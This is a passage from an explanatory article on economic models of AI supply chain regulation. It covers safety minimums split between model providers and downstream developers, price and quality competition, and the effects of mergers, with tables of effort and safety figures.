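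| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without regulation, the companies do equal amounts of safety work. If the law requires the developer to reach 0.49, the provider can stop working on safety because it knows the developer will have to do the work. The product ends up slightly less safe, and the developer barely makes a profit. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lets the provider stop, so a minimum of 0.38 would reduce the product's safety by about a quarter.

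A minimum of 1 for the developer alone doubles the product's safety, but the provider does just enough to keep the developer from giving up. If the provider also has a minimum of 0.5, the product is equally safe and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. The companies could not reach this result just by promising it to each other, because the developer would save money by doing less once the provider had finished its part.

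A low safety minimum backfires only if the provider moves first and knows how the developer will respond, and only if safety brings in revenue. If customers did not care about safety, neither company would work on it voluntarily, so a low minimum could not reduce their effort. Laufer and colleagues also assume that the regulator can measure safety and punish every breach, and in this version of their model the developer has no other provider to choose from. In a competitive market, a provider that neglected safety might lose its customers.

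Fine-tuning can make a model less safe, so a safe model from the provider does not guarantee a safe product. The most questionable assumption in the analysis is that a developer can only add to the original model's safety. Without that assumption, the case for some minimum standard on the finished product is stronger.

The EU could come close to the situation in the second row. From December 2027, a company that builds a recruitment tool on our 7-billion-weight model will have safety duties for the tool, while the model's provider will mainly have documentation and copyright duties. If the requirements for recruitment tools are weak, the provider may leave more of the safety work to its customers.

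### Competition over price and quality

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* looks at product quality, which customers may notice more easily than safety. It models one provider and two competing developers, who prepare their own data, pay the provider to fine-tune and run their models, and sell the results to consumers.

A policy that makes developers compete harder on price can reduce the quality of their products, because developers may do less fine-tuning when lower prices leave them less to gain from it. In this economic model, such a policy benefits consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, presumably because developers then do little fine-tuning and there is less quality to lose. Subsidies for computing power benefit consumers only when these costs are low.

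In the model, policies that increase competition over quality always benefit consumers. They also increase the provider's profits and reduce the developers'. One such policy is preventing companies from making false claims about their AI products.

The result depends on whether consumers can compare the products once they have honest information. This is hard for someone buying a talking bear, who cannot easily find out what it will say after an hour of conversation. A ban on false safety claims would help more if independent testers, such as PIRG, also published their results.

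### What a merger changes

Xu and colleagues model a developer who works with one provider in the first period and can switch to a rival in the second. The first provider sets its fee and decides how much information and how many tools to publish. The developer then decides how much effort to spend adapting the provider's model. Experience with that model makes later work on it easier, but published information also makes it easier to switch.

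When the companies are separate, the developer pays the provider a fee each time someone uses the product. If it earns 5 and pays 2.5, it keeps only half the revenue and has less reason to improve the product. A merger removes the fee. But in this version of the model, the merged company has to keep using its own AI model even if the rival's would be cheaper to adapt.

The table shows the developer's effort in each period, first without learning from experience and then with strong learning. The figures come from applying the paper's formulas to the values in its main illustrations.

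| | Separate, first period | Separate, second period | Merged, first period | Merged, second period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 3.1 | 14.1 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Strong learning | 1.7 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 14.1 |

Without learning, the merger doubles effort in the first period but more than halves it in the second, because an independent developer would have switched to the rival. Consumers and the two merging companies are worse off overall. With strong learning, an independent developer stays with the first provider, which withholds information to make switching harder. In this case, the merger increases effort in both periods.

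The losses from merging come from assuming that the merged company cannot use a rival's AI model. They shrink if it can use one for some of its work. The analysis also assumes that the rival's model is about as capable as the original and that experience with one does not help with the other.

By this reasoning, an integrated provider should do more safety testing than a separate developer, because it keeps all the extra revenue from a safer product. But this holds only for safety that customers will pay for, which may not include protecting other people, such as those shown in Grok's sexualised images.
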